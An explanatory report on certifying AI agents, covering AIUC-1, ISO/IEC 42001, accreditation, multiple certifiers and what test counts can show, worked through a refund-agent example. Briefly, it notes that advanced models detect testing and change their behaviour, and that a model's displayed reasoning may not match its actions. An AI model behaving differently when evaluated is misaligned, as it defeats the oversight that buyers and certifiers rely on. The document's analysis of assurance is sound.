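# Third-party certification of AI agents by multiple certifiers, and who verifies the certifiers

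## What a certificate is and who checks the certifier

In third-party certification of AI agents, an organisation independent of both seller and buyer, called the certifier, examines an agent or the company that makes it, and issues a certificate if the agent or company meets a written standard. An AI agent is an AI model joined to instructions, tools and permissions, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. Buyers already rely on certificates in food safety, healthcare and cybersecurity, where they cannot easily inspect the goods themselves. Agents are harder to certify because they change so often. As more certifiers enter the field, someone also has to check them.

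A retailer might buy an AI agent to issue refunds. The agent would read a customer's complaint, look up the order and send money back through the retailer's payment system, mostly unsupervised. A customer might persuade it to refund goods that nobody bought, or it might misread the returns policy in the same way a thousand times before anyone notices. A week of trials by the retailer's own staff would catch obvious faults, but it would not show how well the agent resists professional fraudsters. The seller may know, but has a reason to play down any weakness.

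The retailer can learn little from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published material on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of them, and no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. The review ran no tests of its own, so some developers that published no results may have tested with great care, but the retailer cannot tell which. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which advocates certification, compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims equally, so a careful seller cannot charge for its care. It argues that publishing more does not solve this, because a firm that documents its product's weaknesses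 gives material to competitors and plaintiffs, while a firm that keeps quiet avoids that risk.

A certificate could break the deadlock if the retailer can believe three things: that it covers the agent the retailer is buying, set up as the retailer will run it; that the test measured the danger the retailer fears; and that the tester was competent and honest. On the second point, a draft standard for evaluating the security of IT products, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, advises purchasers that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties it assessed and the methods it used. A certificate for resisting data theft may be little evidence that an agent resists refund fraud.

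That last belief can be badly wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites. It claimed to verify their privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because a lax certificate is most useful to sites with something to hide. *AI Certification* draws on management research to identify two common failures of certification programmes. In the first, companies display the symbol without adopting the practice it stands for, which seems to be what happened with TRUSTe. In the second, the programme does not achieve its stated goals, for example because it tests rigorously for the wrong danger.

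### Who assesses, and what they produce

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for this field, classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, someone with an interest in using the product examines it, such as a retailer or a purchasing agency. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. A consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control is still performing a first-party assessment.

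The same vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and covers conflicts of interest separately, under impartiality. So a certifier paid by the seller can be independent in this sense and still have a reason to please the seller.

Policy debate often treats these activities as one. For example, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term for assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying. Distinguishing them is useful to the retailer because it can learn different things from each.

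An audit examines records, controls and conduct against stated criteria. An auditor might read the refund logs and check that a person approved every payment above the limit. An evaluation tests what the model or agent does when given tasks or attacks. An evaluator might send the agent forged receipts and count how many it pays. In certification, a third party formally states that the requirements have been met, based on audits, evaluations or both. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, treats an independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification. The certificate does not by itself give the retailer a legal guarantee.

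The meaning of a certificate depends largely on what the certifier examined. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes certification of a company's AI management system, which is evidence of how the company governs its systems, from an examination of how one particular system behaves. If the retailer has only the management certificate, it knows that the seller has a process for reviewing changes to its agents, but not how this agent treats a forged receipt.

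Cryptographic attestation is a newer and much narrower thing. It is a signed statement, checkable by anyone with the right public key, that particular software ran on particular inputs. It could show the retailer that a certain test really did run on a certain version of the agent. Whether the test was any good is a separate matter, which no signature settles. (ISO/IEC use the bare word "attestation" for the issuing of any statement that requirements have been met, with or without cryptography.)

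Even a good evaluation supports only a modest claim. Suppose a certifier makes 300 attempts to cheat the refund agent and every one fails. If the attempts were independent, this gives 95% confidence that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. A retailer facing 500 such attempts a month could still see nearly five succeed, and the figure doesn't cover attacks that the certifier did not think of. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that when somebody has an incentive to hide a capability, one example proves that an agent has it, but no practical amount of testing proves that it does not. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* concludes that a certificate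 should contain only claims about what people can feasibly know about the agent, and expresses doubt that this includes a useful bound on whether an agent will *ever* break a safety rule.

### The chain of checking

The retailer turns to a certifier because it cannot judge the agent, but it probably cannot judge the certifier either. The usual answer is accreditation, a formal finding by a higher body that a certifier is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) notes that a certifier typically needs accreditation before it can offer legitimate certificates. Its examples of accreditation bodies are the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Another party, the scheme owner, writes the standard and sets the rules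 under which certifiers may issue certificates for it.

The certifier therefore checks the seller, the accreditation body checks the certifier, and someone else oversees the accreditation body. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Adding another level doesn't answer this question, because someone would have to check that level too.

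In practice the chain of checks ends somewhere. According to the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an accreditation body can derive its authority from government, public authorities, contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners. A government can pass laws and answers, at least in principle, to voters. Market acceptance depends on the buyers, who needed certification because they could not judge for themselves. A scheme owner may itself be a certifier, in which case it has a commercial interest in the certification being checked. Bodies that belong to a common agreement can also assess one another, but this peer assessment works only as long as the members are willing to fail each other.

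Checks higher up the chain also give the retailer less information about the refund agent. Accreditation assesses the certifier and its work in general. The accreditation body may never have seen the refund agent, and a competent certifier can still misjudge one agent. This is a reason to want a way to check certificates directly, as well as checks on the certifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests both overseeing certifiers and requiring them to be open about their processes. Openness has the added benefit that people outside the chain can find and report bad certificates.

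### What exactly the certificate covers

All this assumes that there is a definite thing to certify, which is less obvious for an agent. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and gives the model the results. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. The retailer adds instructions, such as its returns policy, and sets permissions, such as refunds of up to $50 without approval.

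Certifying the model alone is not enough. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes a trial certification in which a standalone model proved insufficient. The trial made progress because the chosen system already had a real application and good documentation of the software around the model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index run on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A cautious refund agent and a reckless one built on the same model would have the same model certificate.

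So the certificate has to cover the whole assembly, and a change to any part of it may void the result. Some changes are easy to miss. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. The agent can then do more, though nobody has deployed new code. The same happens when the operator of an outside tool rewrites the tool's description. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models, so one new sentence in the instructions, such as "be generous with loyal customers", could matter as much as a new tool.

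The retailer would write that sentence, and it might also raise the refund limit to $500. The seller and the certifier might not hear of it, and the retailer would have voided its own certificate without knowing. The agent's surroundings can change too. Reid and colleagues observe that a growing share of the requests reaching customer-service agents come from other AI agents acting for consumers, so a test that used only human customers may be out of date even if nobody has changed the refund agent since.

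One response is to tie the certificate tightly to what the certifier tested. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a signature that covers one version of the code, one version of the model and one version of the formal description of the business domain. Any change to these makes the certificate invalid. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) does something similar for tools. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes, from the list of the agent's tools, and writes it into the certificate. While the agent runs, the system computes the hash again and allows access only if

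$$H(t) = H_{\text{cert}},$$

where $H(t)$ is the fingerprint of the tools at time $t$. Changes in the agent's memories or in user preferences deliberately leave the hash alone. For closed-source tools the hash covers only the public description, so a payment company could rewrite the inside of its refund tool and the match would still hold.

Tight binding makes it clear what the certificate covers, but the certificate lapses with every update. Ordinary software has the same problem. Common Criteria is an international arrangement under which countries recognise each other's security evaluations of IT products, and its certificates apply only to named versions and configurations. CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that even an update from version 1.0 to 1.0.1 is not covered. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2004) set up two routes to avoid repeating the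 full evaluation each time. The developer analyses the effect of a change and reports it to the authority that oversees evaluations. If the authority agrees that the effect on assurance is minor, it extends the existing certificate to the new version. If the effect is major, an independent evaluator has to examine the product again. Running the same product on a different platform also counts as a change.

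Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose much the same for certificates that cap how independently an agent may operate: a new tool or environment can void the certificate, and small updates get a quicker renewal. But the Common Criteria rules state that no fixed method exists for telling minor changes from major ones, and that a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects. Edits to the comments in source code, for example, are typically minor because the computer never executes them. An agent has few parts that can be edited as safely, because much of what steers it is plain text. The Common Criteria shortcut for minor changes also gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since the original certificate, and new ways of tricking language models appear all the time.

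Narrower certificates would help. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for certifying agents for specific tasks, with a stricter standard for taking action than for handling information, and a still stricter one for actions that are irreversible or financially material. Under this approach, a certificate for answering questions about refunds would not cover paying them.

### Three ways to use several certifiers

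A single certifier may be incompetent or too friendly to the seller. Whether having several is better depends on how buyers and sellers use them, and there are three quite different arrangements.

In the first, many certifiers offer the same service and the seller chooses one. Competition may lower prices and waiting times. It also allows certifier shopping, in which a seller approaches several certifiers and uses only the most favourable result.

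In the second arrangement, one certifier examines the model, another the payment tool, and a third the seller's company. Each can be a specialist, but a fault may lie in how the parts work together, and then no certifier is responsible for it. The Certification Working Group found no well-developed account of who is responsible for what across the layers of an AI system, or of whom a certifier should ask to verify a given claim.

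In the third arrangement, several certifiers examine the same thing and a rule combines their verdicts. The rule might require approval from all of them or only from a majority.

Suppose there are $k$ certifiers, each wrongly passes an unsafe agent with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. If a seller can try them all and hide the refusals, an unsafe agent gets a certificate with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. If all must approve, the probability is $p^k$. With three certifiers and $p$ at 10%, an unsafe agent gets certified 27.1% of the time when the seller can shop around, compared with 10% with a single certifier, 2.8% if a majority must approve, and 0.1% if all three must. But if each certifier also wrongly fails a safe agent 10% of the time, requiring all three approvals rejects 27.1% of safe agents.

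This calculation assumes that the certifiers make their mistakes independently. But three certifiers who run the same published tests will miss the same attacks, and so will three who were trained by the same people or depend on the same few sellers for their income. In the extreme case, where their mistakes coincide completely, the unsafe agent gets past all three 10% of the time, as often as it gets past one, and the two extra examinations the retailer paid for add no information.

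## AIUC-1: a private certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is probably the closest thing on the market to the certificate the retailer wants. It is a standard specifically for AI agents, and a seller must pass both an audit and an evaluation to earn the certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. Sellers can now choose among several audit firms, but AIUC decides which firms may do the audits, runs every evaluation itself, and also sells insurance for AI agents.

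AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) and the research non-profit MITRE, according to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm AIUC approved. A consortium of corporate security chiefs also helps shape it. The consortium had more than 60 members in February 2026 and, according to KPMG (2026), more than 250 in August. Many members presumably work for companies that buy agents, which would give buyers some say in the rules.

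### What the standard requires

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) lists six areas of requirements. Data and privacy covers what the agent may do with customers' information. Security covers attempts to hijack the agent, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. Safety covers harmful output, and reliability covers invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. Accountability requires the seller to name who is responsible for the agent, plan for failures and vet its own suppliers. Society covers misuse for cyberattacks and threats to national security. The retailer's fear of fraudulent refunds belongs mostly under security and reliability.

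AIUC-1 has about 50 requirements, some mandatory and some optional. Aguardic, a compliance software vendor, counts 49, while Adversis' unofficial guide, *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, has 51. The counts probably differ because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Aguardic lists seven requirements on data and privacy, all mandatory, but AIUC was using codes for eight by July 2026, when it wrote its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

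For the retailer, which requirements are optional matters more than the total. The requirement to detect high-risk outputs and have someone review them is optional, according to AIUC, and so is the requirement for mechanisms that let people intervene. Human approval before the agent uses a sensitive tool is a "supplemental control", which the seller may leave out. So a refund agent could presumably earn the certificate even if no person ever approves a refund.

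AIUC's submission to the Board includes a hypothetical example very close to the retailer's problem, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The seller would have to show how its software restricts the agent to approved tools, what limits it places on transactions, and its records of every tool call. A tester would then try to get the agent to act without authority, reach restricted data or take decisions outside its job. The report would give the pass mark, the failures, the repairs, the retest results and the remaining risk. AIUC adds that the institution using the agent decides whether to accept that risk. A pass means little to someone who doesn't know the pass mark, so the retailer should read this report rather than the certificate if it can get a copy.

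### From scoping to certificate

Schellman's account of the process, with the last step from AIUC's submission, runs as follows.

1. The seller settles which of its agents to put forward. Companies with several typically start with the riskiest.
2. AIUC compares the seller's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard, and looks for gaps.
3. AIUC works with the seller to close the gaps, which can mean rewriting policies or changing the software.
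4. AIUC tests the agent for invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful output.
5. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether it meets the standard.
6. AIUC reviews the assessment materials and issues the certificate.

Most organisations take four to eight weeks. Sensiba, an accounting firm that also does these audits, adds that the auditor has to look at production code, configuration and logs as well as policies. AIUC argues in its submission that reviewers should rely on records of what an agent did, such as its tool calls and their results, and should treat the model's written reasoning as unverified. The reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. For a refund agent, the useful record would show which order it looked up, how much it paid and who, if anyone, approved the payment.

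The auditor returns once a year. Between audits, AIUC repeats its technical tests. It does so at least quarterly, according to Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors and holds the certificate for its own agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

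Quarterly testing is frequent by the standards of most certification, but a seller can replace the model under an agent the day after a test. In its submission, AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess a deployed agent after certain changes, including a new model version, system prompt, tool or spending limit. A retailer following that advice would need to reassess the affected controls if it raised the refund limit to $500 or added a sentence to the prompt about being generous to loyal customers. The advice leaves this work to the institution using the agent. AIUC also warns that a provider's certifications do not by themselves show that a customer has configured the product properly, so the retailer would still have to test its own version of the agent or pay someone to do it.

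The certified companies are already fairly varied. KPMG names Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, Harvey, which makes tools for lawyers, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. KPMG's own product aIQ Capture earned the certificate in August 2026. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, followed in November. Fin's product is the most similar of these to the refund agent.

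### What thousands of tests can support

Schellman describes the evaluation as thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the number above 5,000. Suppose the refund agent goes through 5,000 tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $f$ and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-f)^{5000}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

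$$(1-f)^{5000} = 0.05, \qquad f \approx 0.0006.$$

So the tests support a failure rate of at most about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 600 failures in a million similar actions. (For $n$ tests with no failures, the limit is roughly $3/n$.)

An agent that failed 1% of the time would almost certainly fail at least one of 5,000 independent tests, so a large battery of tests is good at exposing agents that are bad in ways the testers have thought of. But the real limit on the failure rate can be much higher than 0.06% for several reasons.

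First, the number of tests may be smaller. KPMG reports that aIQ Capture underwent more than 900 tests but doesn't say how many it failed. If an agent passed 900 independent tests, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.33%, or about 3,300 failures in a million. The tests also cover many dangers, and the retailer cares about only some of them. If 180 of the 900 tests concerned unauthorised payments, the limit for that danger would be about 1.7%.

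AIUC's example report has a place for failures, repairs and retests. Five failures in 5,000 prompts would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.21%. If the seller then repaired the five faults and the tester ran the same 5,000 prompts again with no failures, the limit should not go back to 0.06%, because the seller may have fixed the responses to those five prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The tester would need to use new prompts to support the lower figure.

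The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Test writers often reword one trick many times. If the 5,000 prompts were really 50 tricks in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of a trick succeeded or failed together, the tester would have run only 50 independent tests, and the upper limit would be 5.8%. For the retailer with 500 attempted frauds a month, the limit would rise from less than one successful fraud a month to 29. Real test sets probably lie between these extremes, and a buyer can't tell where from the number of prompts.

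All of these problems have statistical remedies, such as running more tests and more varied ones. Attackers are a harder problem because they choose their inputs. The failure rate is an average over the tester's mix of requests, so it predicts future failures only if future requests come from a similar mix. Ordinary customers' requests may well resemble that mix, but fraudsters look for a request that works and then send it repeatedly.

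If one phrasing in 100,000 makes the agent pay out every time, the agent's average failure rate is only 0.001%, and 5,000 random tests would miss the weakness about 95% of the time. But a fraudster who finds such a phrasing can collect $50 on every attempt and sell the phrasing to others.

Finding a weakness also doesn't always take much skill. At a failure rate of 0.06% per attempt, the limit applied earlier to a million honest customers, a thief who makes 5,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Software could make that many attempts quickly, unless the retailer notices and blocks them.

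AIUC updates its scenarios quarterly, which helps with known attacks. But scenarios drawn from real incidents always lag somewhat behind new attacks, because the incidents have to happen first. For resistance to fraud, the retailer would learn more from a test in which skilled people spend a fixed number of days trying to make this agent pay, changing their approach as they learn. This would estimate what an attack costs, which is harder to turn into a pass mark but more relevant to a fraudster deciding whether to attack.

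### One company in most of the roles

AIUC is the scheme owner, accreditation body and certifier. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. It also advises sellers on how to pass, and it has an insurance business that depends on the results. Outside auditors have a substantial role in judging the documentary evidence, but they need AIUC's approval to do it.

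Zeltser raises three structural questions about this, one of which is scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to submit for certification. A seller with one agent that answers questions and a riskier one that issues refunds could get only the first certified, then advertise the certificate on a page about both. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

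AIUC seems to agree, at least in spirit. In its submission, it proposed a definition of an AI agent for the Financial Stability Board's glossary and recommended that reviews of important systems identify the configuration they assessed, including its prompts and permissions. If AIUC published the same details for each certificate, that would largely resolve Zeltser's worry about scope.

The seller picks the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business, so an auditor that examines the evidence closely may lose clients to one that doesn't. Credit rating agencies have the same well-documented problem. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC reports, an older kind of assurance that accountants provide. Schellman responds to this kind of concern in general terms, saying that it is only an independent assessor, not a consultant or adviser,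 and so has no conflicts of interest. Staying out of consulting does remove one conflict, but the seller can still choose a different auditor next year, and under AIUC-1 the help with closing gaps comes from AIUC anyway.

Zeltser considers his third question the most consequential. AIUC writes the rules, tests against them, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. He cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who has argued that every step involves a conflict of interest. A company that earns money when the scheme grows has a reason to keep the standard and the tests easy to pass and the auditors lenient.

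AIUC's founders argue, Zeltser reports, that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it loses money when a dangerous agent it has certified and insured causes harm. The argument has some force. TRUSTe, a website certifier that often failed to check privacy policies, bore no comparable financial loss when a certified site misused people's data.

How much force depends on some numbers. Suppose that AIUC would earn $F$ from certifying a weak agent, that doing so adds $L$ to the expected insurance losses, and that AIUC itself bears a share $s$ of those losses, with other insurers bearing the rest. Certifying the weak agent is then a bad deal for AIUC only if

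$$sL > F.$$

Suppose $F$ is $40,000 and $L$ is $100,000, both invented figures. If AIUC bears all the losses, it does better to refuse. If it bears 30%, its expected loss is $30,000, so it gains $10,000 by certifying. If the seller buys the certificate without the insurance, $s$ is zero and the founders' argument doesn't apply to that agent. Reputation may still restrain AIUC, but it restrains every certifier to some degree.

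Insurers and buyers also have different needs. An insurer wants to know how risky an agent is, but it can charge more to insure a risky one instead of refusing the certificate. Two agents could then hold identical certificates while AIUC charges one of them three times the premium. The premium would be more informative than the certificate, and the retailer would like to see it. Insurance pays only for the harms that the policy covers, and a retailer's customers may suffer others, such as a wrongly refused refund that nobody ever claims for.

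AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board does not address Zeltser, but it covers some of the same issues. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance, and says that an assessor's conflicts of interest, methods, findings and limitations should be transparent. AIUC also warns that concentration in a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The warning is fair, and it applies to AIUC-1 because AIUC runs the technical tests for every certificate. If its test scenarios miss some way of tricking a refund agent, they miss it for every certified agent.

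### More auditors, and the accountants' body

Several firms have joined Schellman as auditors since February 2026. Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of operational controls. Sensiba began with provisional accreditation during a witness audit, in which an assessor watches the new auditor carry out a real audit. This tests competence better than reading the auditor's procedures. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November.

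The new firms give sellers more choice, but the retailer gains less, because a seller needs only one auditor and no auditor checks another's work. That makes certifier shopping possible, although AIUC's tests limit what a seller can gain from it. A lenient auditor can approve a weak policy on supplier checks but can't make the agent pass the attacks. Leniency would matter most where certification depends mainly on documents. Zeltser says that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the areas of safety and society, and he suggests that buyers ask what testing took place there.

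Some of the firms involved also have ties that a buyer might not expect. When KPMG announced its certificate, it also announced that it was joining the consortium that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the certification could lead to a broader assurance relationship between the two firms. Fieldguide, which holds a certificate after an audit by Schellman, also sells software that auditors can use for AIUC-1 audits, so its possible examiners are the same kind of firm as its customers. There is no sign that either tie affected a result. But in a young market the same few companies tend to write the rules, sell the tools, do the audits and hold the certificates. Each would lose something if AIUC-1 got a bad name, so none is well placed to say publicly that another's certificate is worthless.

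An outside body with its own standing could help here. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, joined AIUC in a combined offering for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

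SOC 2 is the assurance that business customers most often ask software companies for. Licensed independent accountants use its criteria to assess a company's controls over its information systems, as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. They issue a report with their opinion rather than a certificate, although sellers often talk about SOC 2 certification. The two halves of the new offering complement each other reasonably well. The retailer can learn from a SOC 2 report whether the seller controls access to its servers, while AIUC-1 covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions by an agent, which SOC 2 does not.

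The pairing also subjects the auditors to checks that AIUC doesn't run. Accountants need a licence from a US state to sign a SOC 2 report, and they can lose it. Their firms also go through peer review, an AICPA programme in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their work, normally every three years. Several of the AIUC-1 auditors are accounting firms, so they already face peer review for their SOC 2 work.

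Peer review only partly answers the question of who checks the checker. The firm under review generally chooses and pays its reviewer, much as the seller chooses its auditor. Three years is also a long interval between reviews in this field, and a reviewer who samples a few reports may never read the one on the refund agent's seller. More importantly for AIUC-1, peer review examines accounting firms. It would cover the SOC 2 half of the pair, but AIUC's attack scenarios and pass marks, which provide most of the information about how an agent behaves, fall outside an accountant's usual competence and the programme's ordinary scope. The AICPA could close this gap by having independent specialists rerun some of AIUC's tests, but its members earn fees from the new offering, so it too has a stake in the scheme's success.

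The SOC 2 half may also change soon. The AICPA has proposed new criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### Two other designs

The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, also has its own scheme, STAR for AI, with two levels. At the lower level, a company assesses itself against the Alliance's list of controls for AI. At the higher level, an outside auditor examines the company. A self-assessment is weak evidence, but a small company can afford one, and it commits the seller to definite statements. If the seller states that every payment tool has a transaction limit and the retailer finds one without a limit, the retailer has a specific complaint.

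STAR for AI is better than AIUC-1 for comparing sellers' controls but weaker as evidence of how an agent behaves, because neither of its levels depends on testing a particular agent with thousands of attacks. The retailer could use the self-assessments to narrow down a list of sellers, then ask those that remain for test results. It should not treat the lower level as certification, an easy mistake for a hurried buyer because both levels share a name.

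Feng, McDonald and Zhang's 2025 proposal for autonomy certificates defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An outside body would examine the developer's evidence and set the highest level at which the agent may run in a given setting. For example, a refund agent certified up to the approver level could handle cases by itself but would have to ask a person before taking consequential steps. A retailer that switched off the approvals would be running the agent beyond its certificate.

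This would cover whether a person has to approve sensitive actions, which AIUC-1 leaves to the seller. The cap is also much easier to check than a failure rate. The retailer can't verify a claimed failure rate of 0.06%, but it can see whether the approval step is switched on, and so can an insurer or a court after something goes wrong. The cap also limits the damage from an attack that no tester foresaw, provided the person approving the payment would recognise a fraud that fooled the agent.

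That last condition is demanding. The cap doesn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes, so a certifier would still need tests to decide which level is safe. The cap also depends on approvers paying attention. An employee who gets 500 approval requests a day, nearly all of them fine, will probably start approving them without reading them. The agent is then running at the observer level under a certificate for the approver level.

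## ISO/IEC 42001 and EU notified bodies: certifiers checked by accreditation

AIUC approves the auditors who work to its own standard. In most industries, approval comes from a separate organisation that neither writes the standard nor issues the certificates. The main AI certificate that works this way is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI, published in December 2023. EU law sets up a similar arrangement, in which governments decide which certifiers may assess certain high-risk AI systems.

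Suppose the seller of the refund agent holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The retailer can trace it to the certifier that issued it, then to the body that accredited the certifier, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and finally to an international agreement among accreditation bodies.

### What the certificate covers

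ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run its AI work. The company decides which activities the management system will cover and names the people responsible. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, then chooses controls to address them. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping logs of what an AI system did, and the company has to justify leaving any of them out. It also has to audit itself regularly and report the results to its senior managers.

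None of this sets a level of performance for the agent. A seller could decide that wrongly paying 2% of refund claims is an acceptable risk, record the decision, monitor the rate and get the same certificate as a competitor that aimed for 0.1%.

The certificate shows that the company's way of managing AI met the standard for the activities named on the certificate when the certifier checked. As with AIUC-1, the seller chooses what to submit for certification, so the certificate may not cover the refund agent.

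The certificate is still useful if the agent is in scope. When the retailer reports that the agent has started to accept forged receipts, a certified seller should have a person assigned to investigate, logs to examine and a procedure for fixing the fault. The retailer could also seek its own certificate, since IEC (2025) describes the scheme as open to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop or provide them. That would cover matters the seller can't control, such as who at the retailer may raise the refund limit.

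### The certifier's audit

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the rulebook for certifiers of management systems, whether the system concerns quality, the environment or AI. It splits the first audit into two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. Someone who wasn't on the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year for a shorter visit.

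Sampling matters because auditors may not see every agent's records. A company with 20 agents might show them the change records for three. If the refund agent's records are among the other 17, the auditors are assuming that the company treats all its agents alike.

Under the rulebook, the income certifiers get from the companies they certify counts as a threat to impartiality. The rulebook bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems, which is stricter than the arrangement at AIUC. But the seller still chooses and pays the certifier, and can switch to another after the three years.

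An auditor with a decade of experience in factory quality systems may not know what to ask about prompt injection. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It is meant to ensure that they have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI (ISO, 2025). According to a note in the final draft, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025), accreditation bodies can use the document as their criteria. Before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, certifiers had been issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for more than a year without an international standard for what their auditors should know about AI. If a certificate predates ISO/IEC 42006, the retailer could reasonably ask whether the certifier has since met the new requirements.

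### Checking the certifier

Accreditation bodies must also follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. It requires them to examine the certifier's procedures, visit its offices, review client files, check the auditors' qualifications and watch some of the auditors at work. They reassess each certifier at least every five years and look at part of its work at least every two years. An accreditation body may not certify companies in the fields it accredits, or advise certifiers on how to pass its assessment.

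Accreditation covers specific kinds of work, so a certifier that ANAB has accredited for quality management needs a further assessment before it can issue accredited AI certificates. UKAS was still developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 when it responded to the British government's plans of September 2025. The standard itself does not prevent unaccredited certifiers from selling ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so the retailer has to look for the accreditation body's mark and check with that body that the mark is genuine.

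How likely is this kind of checking to catch a bad certifier? Suppose a certifier does 200 audits a year and its accreditation body watches two of them. The chance that it watches the audit of the refund agent's seller in any one year is 1%. If 5% of the certifier's audits are careless, the chance of seeing at least one careless audit in four years is

$$1-(0.95)^{8} \approx 34\%.$$

Even this is generous, because few auditors are careless while an assessor is watching. File reviews improve the odds, since an assessor can choose files after the audit and the auditors don't know which ones will be chosen. The reviews work best on failures that leave traces, such as an audit that should have taken five days and took one. They are less likely to show that an auditor never thought to ask a hard question about refund fraud, because the file would look much the same if the auditor had asked and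 got a good answer.

### How accreditation is suspended

When an accreditation body finds a fault, it normally gives the certifier a deadline to correct it. If the certifier misses the deadline, the accreditation body can suspend the accreditation, narrow it to fewer kinds of work or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 17011 requires the accreditation body to start withdrawal proceedings if it has evidence of fraud or the certifier has deliberately given it false information.

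A suspended certifier can't issue new accredited certificates for the work concerned. Under International Accreditation Forum (IAF) rules, its existing customers had at most six months to move to another accredited certifier, which reviews the earlier audits and may not repeat them. So the seller's certificate could lose its standing because of the certifier's work for somebody else, and the retailer would find out only by checking the certifier's status as well as the certificate.

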